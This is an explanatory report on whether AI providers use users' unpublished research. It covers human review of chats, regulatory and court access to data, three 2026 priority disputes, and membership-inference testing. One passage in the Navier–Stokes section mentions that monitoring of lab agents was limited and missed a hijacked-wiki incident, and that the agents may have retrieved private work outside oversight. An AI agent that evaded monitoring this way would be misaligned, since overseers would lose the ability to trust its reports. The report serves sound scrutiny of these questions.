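The researchers saw only labels, but they could still do a fairly detailed analysis. Software checked whether a scientist's next message on a scientific task, in the same conversation and within seven days, asked the model to clarify, check or revise its work. For the average scientist, this happened after 31.8% of requests. Liao and colleagues found that these follow-ups were more common when a request needed more scientific expertise, and they compared seven fields and three age groups. This analysis required software to process each message, follow conversations over time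 and connect them with facts about the users.

The published categories are too broad to reveal anyone's discovery. For instance, reading and learning accounted for 27.7% of the average scientist's messages, and requests to carry out a whole research project for 0.4%. But Codreanu and colleagues at Google sorted Gemini conversations into finer categories, using a taxonomy that divides scientific work into tasks within individual subfields.

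In *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a summary of *Nature*'s report, 许 (2026) notes that keeping people away from the messages protected the scientists' privacy but meant that nobody could check the labels by hand. Outsiders must also take OpenAI's word that its researchers saw only labels, because they cannot inspect the system that produced them.

OpenAI was analysing scientists' requests before this study. Its July announcement included figures from the previous month on the kinds of research task people requested and how long each would have taken a person. Among the heaviest users in each field, the top 20%, nearly 7% of requests were for tasks that would take four hours or more, compared with 3.5% among other researchers. To make this comparison, OpenAI had to group researchers by field and rank them by how much they used its products.

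The three outside groups that used Anthropic's analysis tool came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each studied about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026, and the company is publishing the totals. Others can use these to check the studies' conclusions, but not to find out how else the company has analysed the same data.

According to Research POP's summary of Howarth's article, agreements may deal separately with de-identified analysis, aggregated information, retention and human review. A contract that forbids only training may therefore permit these four, so an institution negotiating one should ask about them too.

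### What the Project Lily documents show

The best evidence of human review comes from leaked material on Project Lily, in which OpenAI's contractors read and rate real ChatGPT conversations. Cox, who described the programme in September 2026, had seen instruction guides, messages from the contractors' Slack channels, the rating system and some of the users' prompts. Contractors choose a task from a dashboard, which shows them a real prompt. Under one guide, replies should be accurate, clear and "appropriately warm". Others are for training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as a person.

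This work is separate from the safety reviews OpenAI had announced, in which it looks for users who may be planning to hurt someone. The users in Project Lily had not necessarily done anything to attract attention. Some had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote to itself, which suggests they did not expect a person to read it. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox they did not think users knew people were reading them.

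OpenAI replied that it runs conversations through a version of its masking model, Privacy Filter, before contractors see them, but acknowledged that some personal details get through. The company warns in its description of the filter that the model can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous references, especially in short passages. Scientific writing is full of uncommon identifiers, such as sample numbers, internal compound names and the nicknames of unpublished datasets, which a filter built to recognise phone numbers may well leave in place. OpenAI instructs contractors in its guides to escalate any task that contains personal information, but by then at least one person has read it.

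OpenAI confirmed part of the account, so there is little doubt that people read real conversations to improve its models. The leak also clarified a vague part of OpenAI's May policy, in which the company reserves the right to disclose personal data to vendors and service providers. The policy's examples range from web hosting to payment processing. They do not include people who rate conversations, although the general wording would cover them.

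Other companies, including Anthropic, also use human reviewers. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information its contractors see, but that those working on personalisation may access some of it. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, points to a 2025 ruling by the EU's top court that the company collecting people's data must inform them, so OpenAI could not leave this to its contractors.

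An individual researcher can learn less from the leak. The dashboard shows no usernames, so even a contractor who wanted to help could not look up whether a particular chemist's draft had passed through it. The contractor might recognise the draft if its contents identified the chemist, but would have to remember it among a great many tasks. Leaked guides also go out of date quickly. A company can change its filter, instructions or choice of conversations the week after publication, and outsiders would need another leak to find out.

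### What Canadian regulators could compel

Regulators can demand answers that a journalist or customer cannot. The longest published inquiry of this kind is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), conducted with the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. It began in April 2023, when one person complained that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed their personal information without consent. The four regulators widened the inquiry the next month and published their report on May 6, 2026.

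Canadian privacy commissioners concluded that OpenAI had used personal information about ChatGPT's Canadian users, or from Canadian sources, to develop and run the product. They also found that OpenAI was still training models on datasets from before ChatGPT's launch that contained Canadians' personal information. These findings go beyond a privacy policy because they concern what the company did. But the first does not separate what users typed from what OpenAI gathered elsewhere, and the second concerns data collected before ChatGPT had any users. Neither identifies a specific prompt that was used to train a specific model.

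The level of detail comes partly from the regulators' methods. OpenAI gave them long written answers through its lawyers, including results from its own tests of its privacy measures. They interviewed several employees, some at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. They also tested ChatGPT in their own laboratory as an ordinary user would, creating accounts and trying the data export tool. They used news articles and outside research only for context. The methods they list do not include searching the training datasets for a given person's text. Much of the evidence about OpenAI's internal practices therefore came from OpenAI, though a company has more reason to be careful when answering a regulator than when answering a customer.

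The investigation took three years and covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models in use when it began. OpenAI had replaced both long before the report appeared. The company told the regulators about newer privacy measures, but it had applied these only to later models. It also disputed the regulators' jurisdiction, but they rejected its arguments.

Anyone may complain to a privacy regulator, but the regulator decides what to investigate and receives the company's answers. The law also limits what it can investigate. Canada's privacy laws protect personal information, and an unpublished proof might not count as that once the provider has removed the author's name. A mathematician who complains that a company learned their method would be asking the regulator to protect something closer to a trade secret.

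### The order for 20 million conversations

Courts can compel a provider to hand over users' conversations. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers asked for users' conversations to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI says the Times demanded 1.4 billion of them at one point, and later 20 million. The company objected that this would expose highly personal conversations from people with no connection to the case.

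In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified conversations, a random sample from consumer accounts between December 2022 and November 2024. OpenAI had proposed searching them itself and handing over only the relevant ones. Wang declined to reconsider in December, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, about two years after The New York Times sued. A protective order restricts who can see the conversations.

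The sample is large, but it would probably miss any given conversation. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations from the period (an invented figure), the sample would contain one in a thousand. For a researcher who had 200 conversations in that time, the chance that at least one was in the sample would be about 18% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18). The researcher could not check, because only the publishers' lawyers and experts have access and OpenAI has removed the names.

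The publishers wanted to know what ChatGPT wrote to its users, which is a separate question from whether OpenAI trained on the conversations. A log records what a user sent and what the model replied. Even a complete set of logs can therefore show only that OpenAI received a draft on a certain day, not whether the company later copied it into a training dataset.

The same litigation also gave the publishers access to OpenAI's training data. In November 2024 they told the court that their lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching it on two machines that OpenAI had set up for them. They said that OpenAI's engineers had then accidentally erased their programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI disputed that account. A lawsuit can therefore give outsiders access to training data, but it requires court supervision, expert staff and enough money to sue. The publishers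 also knew exactly what text to look for. A researcher could search in the same way for sentences from a user's draft, but would find nothing if the provider had rewritten the conversation as a practice problem.

### What an access request returns

Users can ask a provider for their own data without going to court. EU law gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and to information about why it uses the data. The company normally has one month to answer and can take two more if the request is complex. California allows 45 days, plus one 45-day extension. Under its policy, OpenAI accepts requests through a web page or by email, and anyone can export their ChatGPT history from the account settings.

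An export contains the user's conversations and account data. In response to a formal request, the company may also describe how it uses such data, for example by saying that it may train models on conversations when the user's settings allow it. Even if that description is complete and correct, the user may still not know whether the company trained on their conversations, because the description applies to everyone with the same settings.

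Training data is harder for users to obtain. Under EU law, the right of access generally does not apply when a company can show that it cannot identify the person in the data. A provider that has separated conversations from accounts before training can rely on this exception, so a step that protects users' privacy also helps the provider avoid disclosing what it used. OpenAI's promise not to re-identify anyone is another obstacle, because the company would have to reconnect the text with its author to tell a user which examples were theirs.

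There may be a way round this, because the EU exception stops applying if the person supplies extra information that makes identification possible. A researcher could send the provider an unusual sentence from their draft and ask whether it appears in any training dataset. The provider might dispute that it has to run such a search, and a negative answer would cover only that wording. Still, the request takes little effort, and the provider is able to check whether the sentence is there.

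An ordinary data export can show what text the provider held and when the user sent it. Anyone claiming that a model learned from their work must first establish both. Researchers should request the export before deleting any chats, because deletion can destroy their own evidence while leaving the provider with a de-identified copy.

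## Three disputes over unpublished research in 2026

In 2026, researchers in New York, Dresden and Copenhagen said they had shared unpublished work with an AI model before its provider announced a similar result. None claimed to have proof that the provider had used their conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic both issued denials, covering different periods and kinds of use.

### Navier–Stokes and the Codex drafts

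The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which many mathematicians study as a step towards the full problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for either a proof that flows with no outside force always stay smooth (versions A and B of the problem) or an example of a flow that breaks down, possibly under a smooth force (versions C and D).

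Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, saw a possible way to use the force to make a solution blow up. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how they combine an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a cascade that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the combined force was not smooth, so the method did not yet meet Clay's conditions.

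Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician working in a private capacity, set out to make the force smooth. They used several AI models for about a year, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex. Progress was slow until August 15, 2026, when they obtained blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations. A week later they had verified the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can check.

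OpenAI began training a new internal model on August 28. On September 1 it heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and it set teams of AI agents to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems, gave them the Euler proof, and had a solution to versions C and D of Navier–Stokes on September 5.

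Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on September 3 because he thought the rumour might be about him. On September 6 he spoke twice with OpenAI staff, including Sébastien Bubeck, who leads its mathematics team. He and Alpöge published just before midnight on September 7, earlier than planned, and OpenAI announced its result about 12 hours later.

Buckmaster's two main claims about how OpenAI reached its result were that it sent its first prompt only after hearing about his work, and that it took the forced route, which almost nobody else he knew of was pursuing. He did not claim that OpenAI had trained on his drafts. "I do not know whether our data was used," he wrote, and "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

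The same day, after reading OpenAI's account, he went a little further in a post collected in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026). He argued that OpenAI was openly admitting to using training data from after his discovery, and asked whether it was ethical to use a customer's data to scoop that customer. But OpenAI had given the date when training began, not when the data was collected. A model trained in September can learn from text collected in the spring. The timing means the August drafts could have been used in training, but doesn't show that they were.

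The two sides also disagree about credit. Buckmaster says that Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be left off a proposed paper. In TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says he never tried to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work, and only thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's proof. This dispute explains much of the anger, but it has no bearing on what the model learned from.

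### What OpenAI's denials covered

OpenAI's answers became firmer over a few days, but the firmest one also covered a shorter period.

| Date | What OpenAI said | Period covered | Routes denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 6 | The model did not look up user data (as Buckmaster recalls) | Not specified | Look-up |
| September 8 | Its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before publication | Until the pair published | Reading by those researchers, and look-up |
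| September 8 | It was unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's usage had helped its models, but OpenAI could not rule it out | No limit given | None |
| September 9 | Buckmaster's recent Codex prompts could not have influenced the system | The last two months | All, including training |

OpenAI gave the last statement to The New York Times. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes the company as saying "categorically" that the prompts could not have "influenced the system in any way, including training". The investigation that OpenAI later cited likewise covered only the pair's recent sessions.

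The two months, from about July 9 to September 9, include the breakthrough of August 15. If the statement is true, the drafts of the Euler proof did not help OpenAI's model. The statement does not cover the roughly ten months before that, when the pair chose the forced route and improved on earlier results. Sessions from those months would have been less valuable because they contained no finished proof for the Euler equations, but they could still have made a model slightly more likely to try the forced route. OpenAI's September 8 assessment of that possibility, as unlikely but not excluded, still stands.

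OpenAI may have chosen two months because it knew that new conversations take longer than that to be filtered and added to a training dataset. If so, its denial would be easy to support for recent prompts but much harder for old ones. The company may also have been answering a narrower question from a reporter. OpenAI could clear this up by giving the date of the newest user conversation in the model's training data.

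The September 9 statement also covers only Buckmaster's Codex prompts, not any prompts Alpöge may have sent or anything either man may have typed into ChatGPT. The omission might not matter, since Buckmaster paid for his group's tools, but a complete denial would cover both men and every OpenAI product they used.

Other OpenAI staff denied the more direct routes. Bubeck told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security computers without live web access. Brown also acknowledged that OpenAI's monitors used to run only on deployed models, not during evaluations. TNW adds that no monitoring system had caught an earlier incident involving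 a hijacked German wiki. OpenAI says it did monitor and isolate the Navier–Stokes agents, but the denial that they looked up the pair's work is only as reliable as that monitoring.

Two outsiders were less careful than Buckmaster. Joseph Perla, who runs the software company TrustedRouter, said all the labs read users' chats and copy ideas every day. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, wrote that OpenAI had not trained on the pair's input and called the insinuation unfair. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) is closer to the evidence. It finds no proof that the pair's private work trained the model, but notes that the terms for personal Codex accounts could have allowed it.

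### Andreas Thom and the non-sofic group

Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden, had raised a similar question a month earlier. He works in group theory, which studies sets of operations, such as rotations or shuffles, that combine in an orderly way. A group is called sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes. For more than two decades, nobody knew whether every group was sofic. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced ten new results, including a non-sofic group constructed by its Astra model.

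Over the preceding months, Thom and a colleague had discussed closely related mathematics with ChatGPT, including extensions of Thom's published work with Gábor Kun. Thom turned off model training on June 29, but OpenAI's terms would still have let the company train on the earlier conversations.

Soon after the announcement, Thom wrote to Bubeck and Mark Sellke, another OpenAI researcher. According to The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?*, he asked whether the conversations were "part of the training data or accessible to the reasoning process". Sellke replied, "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

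Thom made the exchange public in September, when he saw that OpenAI had been more cautious about Buckmaster's data. He argued that Sellke's answer could only have addressed direct access, and called it "plainly dishonest". But Thom had explicitly asked about training, so the most natural reading is that Sellke denied both direct access and training. If so, Sellke was more certain about Thom's conversations than OpenAI was about Buckmaster's a month later. Sellke may have had good reason to be, for example because Astra's training data was older than the relevant chats, but he gave none. If he meant only direct access, he left the training question unanswered.

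Thom has not claimed that OpenAI used his chats. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that he asked the company to disclose the basis for its denial. As of September 10, OpenAI had not publicly responded to his posts. His suspicion rests partly on the approach Astra took. Most specialists thought methods based on quantum games were more promising than the one he had developed with Kun, so he was surprised by Astra's detailed knowledge of his techniques.

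He also objects to the practice even if it is permitted, and regardless of what happened to his own conversations. InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, says he considers it ethically unacceptable for users' unpublished research to improve models that then compete with them to publish.

### The Copenhagen group and Anthropic's enzyme system

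Anthropic faced a similar complaint from biologists. In September 2026 it announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. The system resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, recognised Anthropic's finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched their work. Mestre called it "essentially the same finding", according to Hunt's CNN report, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Mestre did not allege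 deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them. The first claim goes further than Anthropic's consumer terms require, since they permit training by default, and it can be read in at least three ways. Anthropic may never have used that permission. It may have meant only the model that ran the search, whose training data could have predated the 2025 change in terms or excluded chats. Or it may have meant only raw transcripts, which would not rule out training on material derived from them.

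A short clarification would show which reading is correct, but none has appeared in the coverage of the dispute. The answer also does not rule out indirect effects of human review, which Anthropic uses to improve its models, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Project Lily*.

The second part of the answer is easier to interpret. If the biology team had no access, its members could not have read the Copenhagen drafts and steered the agents towards them. Access logs could confirm that the team had no access, but its members could still have steered the agents using something they had heard at a conference or read in a paper.

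### Other ways to reach a similar result

Published work is the best rival explanation in both mathematical cases. OpenAI's 166-page proof refers to the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on that work. Anyone who read those papers would have known that the remaining step was to find a cascade whose combined force was smooth. Two teams trying to fill the same gap from the same papers are likely to produce related proofs.

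The same is true of the non-sofic group. The key step in that result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and Thom was an author of the second, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. A model could have learned his techniques from the paper without seeing his chats. All ten results cost about $2,000 in computing, so the model could also cheaply try approaches that human specialists thought too unpromising to spend years on.

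A close match with unpublished work would be stronger evidence than a shared interest in forcing, because published work cannot explain it. On September 8, when Alpöge had begun reading OpenAI's proof, he wrote that so far it looked more like another, unreleased Euler proof that he and Buckmaster had than like the work they had released. This was an early impression from one of the people involved. OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the approaches appear to be different", as Axios reported. Bubeck told reporters that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method to the pair's but that the Euler proof was totally different.

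OpenAI admits that a rumour prompted it to start when it did. If the rumour included the method, it could also explain the route OpenAI took. Bryan wrote that OpenAI pursued a path based partly on "rumors of a strategy that might work", and Alpöge had received tips that someone had passed on news of the pair's progress. But OpenAI says it had heard only that problems had been solved, and that it assigned separate groups of agents to prove smoothness and to find a breakdown.

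This detail matters because the forced route was unusual. According to Scientific American, most experts left the force out of the equations because they assumed it made no difference to whether a flow could blow up. Buckmaster therefore saw OpenAI's choice as a red flag, and did not think a model would choose that route within days of receiving the problem. But versions C and D include the force, so agents told to work on them would have had it from the start. The agents' prompts would show whether OpenAI's description is right.

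The rumour also contained errors that make it look more like gossip that changed as it spread than like a summary of the drafts. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at the research group Epoch AI, tried to trace it and was told that in the original version Claude had proved both Navier–Stokes and another Millennium problem, the Hodge conjecture, true. The people at OpenAI who were spreading it could not trace it to anyone outside the company. A reader of the Codex sessions would have known that the pair had solved neither problem and were trying to make the equations fail. Bubeck says he learned only on the call that their result was about Euler. These errors are not evidence about whether OpenAI trained on the sessions.

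Independent discovery is more plausible in a crowded field, and AI models had made such problems accessible to several groups at once. Within three hours of Buckmaster and Alpöge's announcement, Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and two colleagues announced that they had reached an Euler singularity by a third route, without an outside force, although the mathematician Terence Tao noted that part of the rigorous argument was still missing. On November 20, as Tao described that month, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that Navier–Stokes can blow up with no outside force.

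In biology, two teams can agree for an even simpler reason. An enzyme system exists in nature whether or not anyone has written about it, so teams searching similar databases for similar patterns can find the same one. Mathematicians who solve the same problem may write very different proofs, so a match between proofs can be better evidence of where they came from. An investigator would learn little from the enzyme case without also comparing how each team searched.

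People may also have guided the models. Bubeck had told Alpöge that OpenAI's model produced its proof "with very little human input". Buckmaster says he learned during the call that a whole team had worked on the problem, starting with easier ones, and that somebody had used Codex to write the prompt he had been shown. OpenAI itself describes a good deal of steering: staff moved agents between problems, gave them the Euler proof, encouraged different approaches and used Codex to pass on the most useful findings. Bubeck says the team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not contribute to the mathematics. But someone who has heard which approach works needs little expertise to tell agents to try it.

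### How much a similarity proves

One way to weigh these explanations is to use a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing a similar result if the provider used the conversations, divided by the probability of seeing one if it did not. Here, "used" means that the conversations contributed to the result.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, with invented numbers, a provider solves a problem that one of its users was working on. Users' conversations contributed to the result in 50 of the cases (5%). The provider's solution closely resembles the user's work in 30 of those 50 (60%). It also does so in 190 of the other 950 (20%), because both sides read the same papers or had the same idea. A close resemblance is therefore three times as likely when conversations contributed (a likelihood ratio of 3). But conversations contributed in only 30 of the 220 cases with a close resemblance,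 or about 14%.

The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

A 5% probability is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 3 gives 3 to 19, which is a probability of 3 ÷ 22, or about 14% again. The similarity nearly triples the probability of use, but use remains unlikely.

The result depends heavily on what the two pieces of work have in common. All the ratios in this table are invented.

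| What the provider's result shares with the user's work | Likelihood ratio | Probability of use, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The problem, which was already famous | 1 | 5% |
| An approach set out in published papers | 1.2 | 6% |
| An uncommon approach | 3 | 14% |
| An uncommon approach and several unpublished choices | 10 | 34% |
| A peculiar unpublished step that nobody else would need | 50 | 72% |

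Buckmaster and his critics can therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about what they suggest. The third row is about right if almost nobody would have tried a smooth force, but the second is better if any team that read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers would have. A specialist could narrow the disagreement by comparing the proofs line by line and looking for choices that neither the problem nor the published papers explain.

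The starting probability matters just as much. With a ratio of 3, someone who starts at 1% ends at about 3%, and someone who starts at 20% ends at 43%. It should reflect the type of account, the user's settings and the dates of the chats. For instance, if Thom's relevant chats all took place after June 29, OpenAI's policy would have excluded them from training, and the starting probability should be much lower.

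A conversation can also be used in training without affecting the result. Suppose there is a 60% chance that OpenAI trained on some of Thom's earlier chats and, if it did, a 5% chance that those chats helped with the proof. The chance that they contributed is then 3%.

A denial is evidence too, but often weak. For example, a provider might issue a flat denial in 95% of cases where it had not used the data and in 60% of cases where it had, perhaps because its staff didn't know. The denial would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.63, which would lower the probability from 14% to 9%. A denial that explains how the company checked would lower it further, because a company that had used the data would find such a denial harder to issue.

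Three complaints in one year do not show a pattern either. If 300 research groups had each discussed a problem with a model before its provider solved it, and one solution in five resembled the group's work by coincidence, 60 groups would have some reason for suspicion even if the provider had used nobody's conversations. Such coincidences will become more common as AI companies announce more discoveries.

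### Which records would settle each case

In the Navier–Stokes dispute, the researchers could say what kind of OpenAI accounts they had and whether training was switched on. TNW counts these details, along with the logs of OpenAI's agents, among the facts that would settle the dispute. If the pair had opted out, or used only a business account that OpenAI excludes from training, training on their sessions would have broken OpenAI's own rules, and Buckmaster would in effect be asking whether OpenAI had done so. If training was on, OpenAI would need to search the whole year's datasets behind its internal model, including any material derived from the sessions.

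Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, suggests in his blog post *A Modest Proposal* that mathematicians should demand to know which agents and training data OpenAI used, what prompts it gave the agents and when. In logs of the agents' work, the prompts would show whether people had steered the agents towards a smooth force, and the retrieved text would show whether the agents had seen the drafts. But the logs would not show what the model had learned before the search began, so the training data would still need to be checked.

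Thom's case may take less to resolve. OpenAI could start by giving the date of the newest conversations in the data used to train the version of Astra that found the proof. If that date is earlier than Thom's first relevant chat, that version can't have been trained on his relevant chats. If it is later, OpenAI would have to check whether any of his conversations from before June 29 entered the data, directly or in rewritten form. Finding one would show that his question was justified, but to show that the conversation helped Astra find the proof, OpenAI would have to compare Astra with a model trained without it.

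For the enzyme system, the most useful record is the full, dated instructions that people at Anthropic gave the agents, because Mestre suspects human guidance more than copying. His explanation would be much weaker if the agents began with a broad request and narrowed the search themselves. If someone told them early on to look for this kind of system, it would matter where that person got the idea. Anthropic would also have to say which versions of Claude ran the search, and whether its statement about user transcripts covers all of their training data.

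## Testing a model for text it may have been trained on

An outsider who cannot see a provider's records can still test the model. Training on a text makes the model predict that text slightly better, so a text that it predicts unusually well may have been in its training data. Tests of this kind are called membership inference. Under good conditions, they can show that a model was trained on a collection of texts. They are much worse at identifying a single text that the model saw once, and an outsider cannot establish how often they wrongly flag a text that was not in the training data.

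### How the test works

The tester gives the model a text and records the probability the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. The simplest score is the model's average surprise, called the loss:

loss = −(1/*n*) × [log *p*(token 1) + log *p*(token 2) + … + log *p*(token *n*)]

A low loss means the model predicted the text well. The tester chooses a threshold and flags any text whose loss falls below it. The true positive rate is the share of members the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces both rates.

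Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen member (a text in the training data) as more likely to be a member than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. A test can have a fairly good AUC and still detect almost no members at the low false positive rate that an accusation requires.

The main weakness of the loss is that some texts are easy to predict anyway. A standard contract clause has a low loss even if the model never saw that contract, and a page of original mathematics may have a high loss even if the model trained on it. A reference-model score corrects for this by subtracting the loss under a second model that did not train on the text:

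score = loss under the tested model − loss under the reference model

Suppose a draft has a loss of 2.9 under the tested model and 3.0 under the reference, while a contract has a loss of 1.2 under both. The draft scores −0.1 and the contract scores 0, so the draft is more suspicious despite its higher loss.

Another score, Min-K%, averages the loss over only the least probable tokens, such as the bottom 20%. A text the model wasn't trained on usually contains a few words to which the model gives a low probability, and training on the text should raise those probabilities.

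### Early results and a flaw in the samples

Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced membership inference against modern machine-learning models in 2016. They trained a program to recognise a model's training examples from how confident the model was in its answers. Rezaei and Liu measured this attack on seven image classifiers in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) and found AUCs from 0.52 to 0.91. The two highest, 0.91 and 0.82, came from classifiers that labelled nearly all their training images correctly but no more than a third of new ones. The attack never detected more than 0.06% of training images when they set the false positive rate at a few in ten thousand or lower.

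Language models are harder to test, because they train on far more text and often see each document only once. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) found that existing tests did little better than chance on models whose training data was public. Other researchers had reported AUCs of around 0.8, but many of them had compared older texts the model had trained on with newer texts it had not, so their tests may have detected the texts' age instead.

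The members in WikiMIA, a widely used test set, are Wikipedia articles from before 2017, and the non-members are articles from after the start of 2023, so they describe different events. Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr trained a simple program to separate the two groups by counting words, without using a language model. It detected 94.7% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%, far better than the best membership test. A test could therefore score well on WikiMIA by detecting an article's age.

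*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed the difference in dates. It used models whose developers had published the shuffled order of the training data, and tested versions saved partway through training. Texts the model had already been trained on were members, and texts later in the order were non-members. Word-counting programs could no longer separate the two groups. Six published membership tests also failed, with AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 across five models.

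### The strongest tests so far

These tests were cheap, so a better-funded tester might do better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models to find out. They trained each model on a random half of a collection of web text, so for any text, some reference models had been trained on it and others had not. Each attack used 128 reference models.

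When the models saw each text once, in training runs of a typical length for their size, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.553 for the largest model, which had about a billion weights. Repeating the data raised the AUC for one model from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. But whether the test classified an individual text as training data could change when the researchers changed only the random order of the training data.

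*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that trains a copy of the model to complete a text from its opening, on the theory that the copy will learn this more easily for texts the model has seen before. On Wikipedia articles chosen to reduce date differences between members and non-members, the method's best AUC was 0.606, compared with 0.506 for a refined version of Min-K%. It reached 0.924 on scientific papers, but all the non-members there were newer than the members, the same flaw as in WikiMIA. The method also requires the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release for their leading models.

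The most informative experiment is in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026). The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes the data and training order of its OLMo models. The researchers repeated a late stage of training for one of these models, which has a billion weights, and changed only the data, by inserting one document from each of 7,814 pairs. They matched the documents in each pair by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose which one to insert. The institute's model served as a near-perfect reference, because it had been trained on the same data in the same order except for the insertions.

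Training on a document once made each of its tokens about 2% more probable on average. In 85% of pairs, the inserted document gained more than its partner. But the gains varied so much between documents that the test detected only 3.8% of the documents used in training, at a false positive rate of 1%. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%. Without a reference model, no score detected more than 1.6%.

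When the researchers set a separate threshold for each kind of text, the test detected 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. A short coding question sent to a chatbot might therefore be easier to detect than a long draft, if the tester had an equally good reference model and similar posts that the tested model had not been trained on.

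### Why an outsider cannot measure false alarms

Researchers can measure a test's false positive rate when they control the training. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that an outside accuser cannot do this in a real dispute. The accuser has to show that the test result would be unlikely if the provider had not trained on the text, which requires knowing how models trained the same way but without the text would score on it. The accuser has only one model, doesn't know what else is in its training data, and could not afford to retrain it.

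Testing the same model on other texts does not show how often the test would give a false alarm on the disputed text. In an artificial example from Zhang and colleagues, a model that never saw the disputed text still has a 50% chance of predicting it very well, depending on how training happened to go, but always predicts other unseen texts badly. A tester who tries a thousand other unseen texts will find no false alarms and may report a rate of zero, even though the true rate for the disputed text is 50%.

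The comparison texts also have to resemble the disputed one. Texts written after the model's training cutoff cannot have been in its training data, but they differ from the disputed text in date. Some researchers reduce this difference by comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff. This method doesn't test older texts, and the provider may have collected a particular source long before the cutoff.

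An author could also use unpublished drafts for comparison, as Maini, Jia and colleagues suggest in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024). Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text changes what other people write. If J.K. Rowling had picked the name "Harry Potter" at random over "Leo Osborne", a model that had never trained on her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it would have learned the name from reviews, news and Wikipedia.

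This objection is weaker for private conversations, since other people cannot quote a draft they have not seen. It applies again once the researcher gives a talk or posts a preprint about the same work. The drafts a researcher shared may also be more polished than the ones they did not share, and polished writing may be easier for a model to predict.

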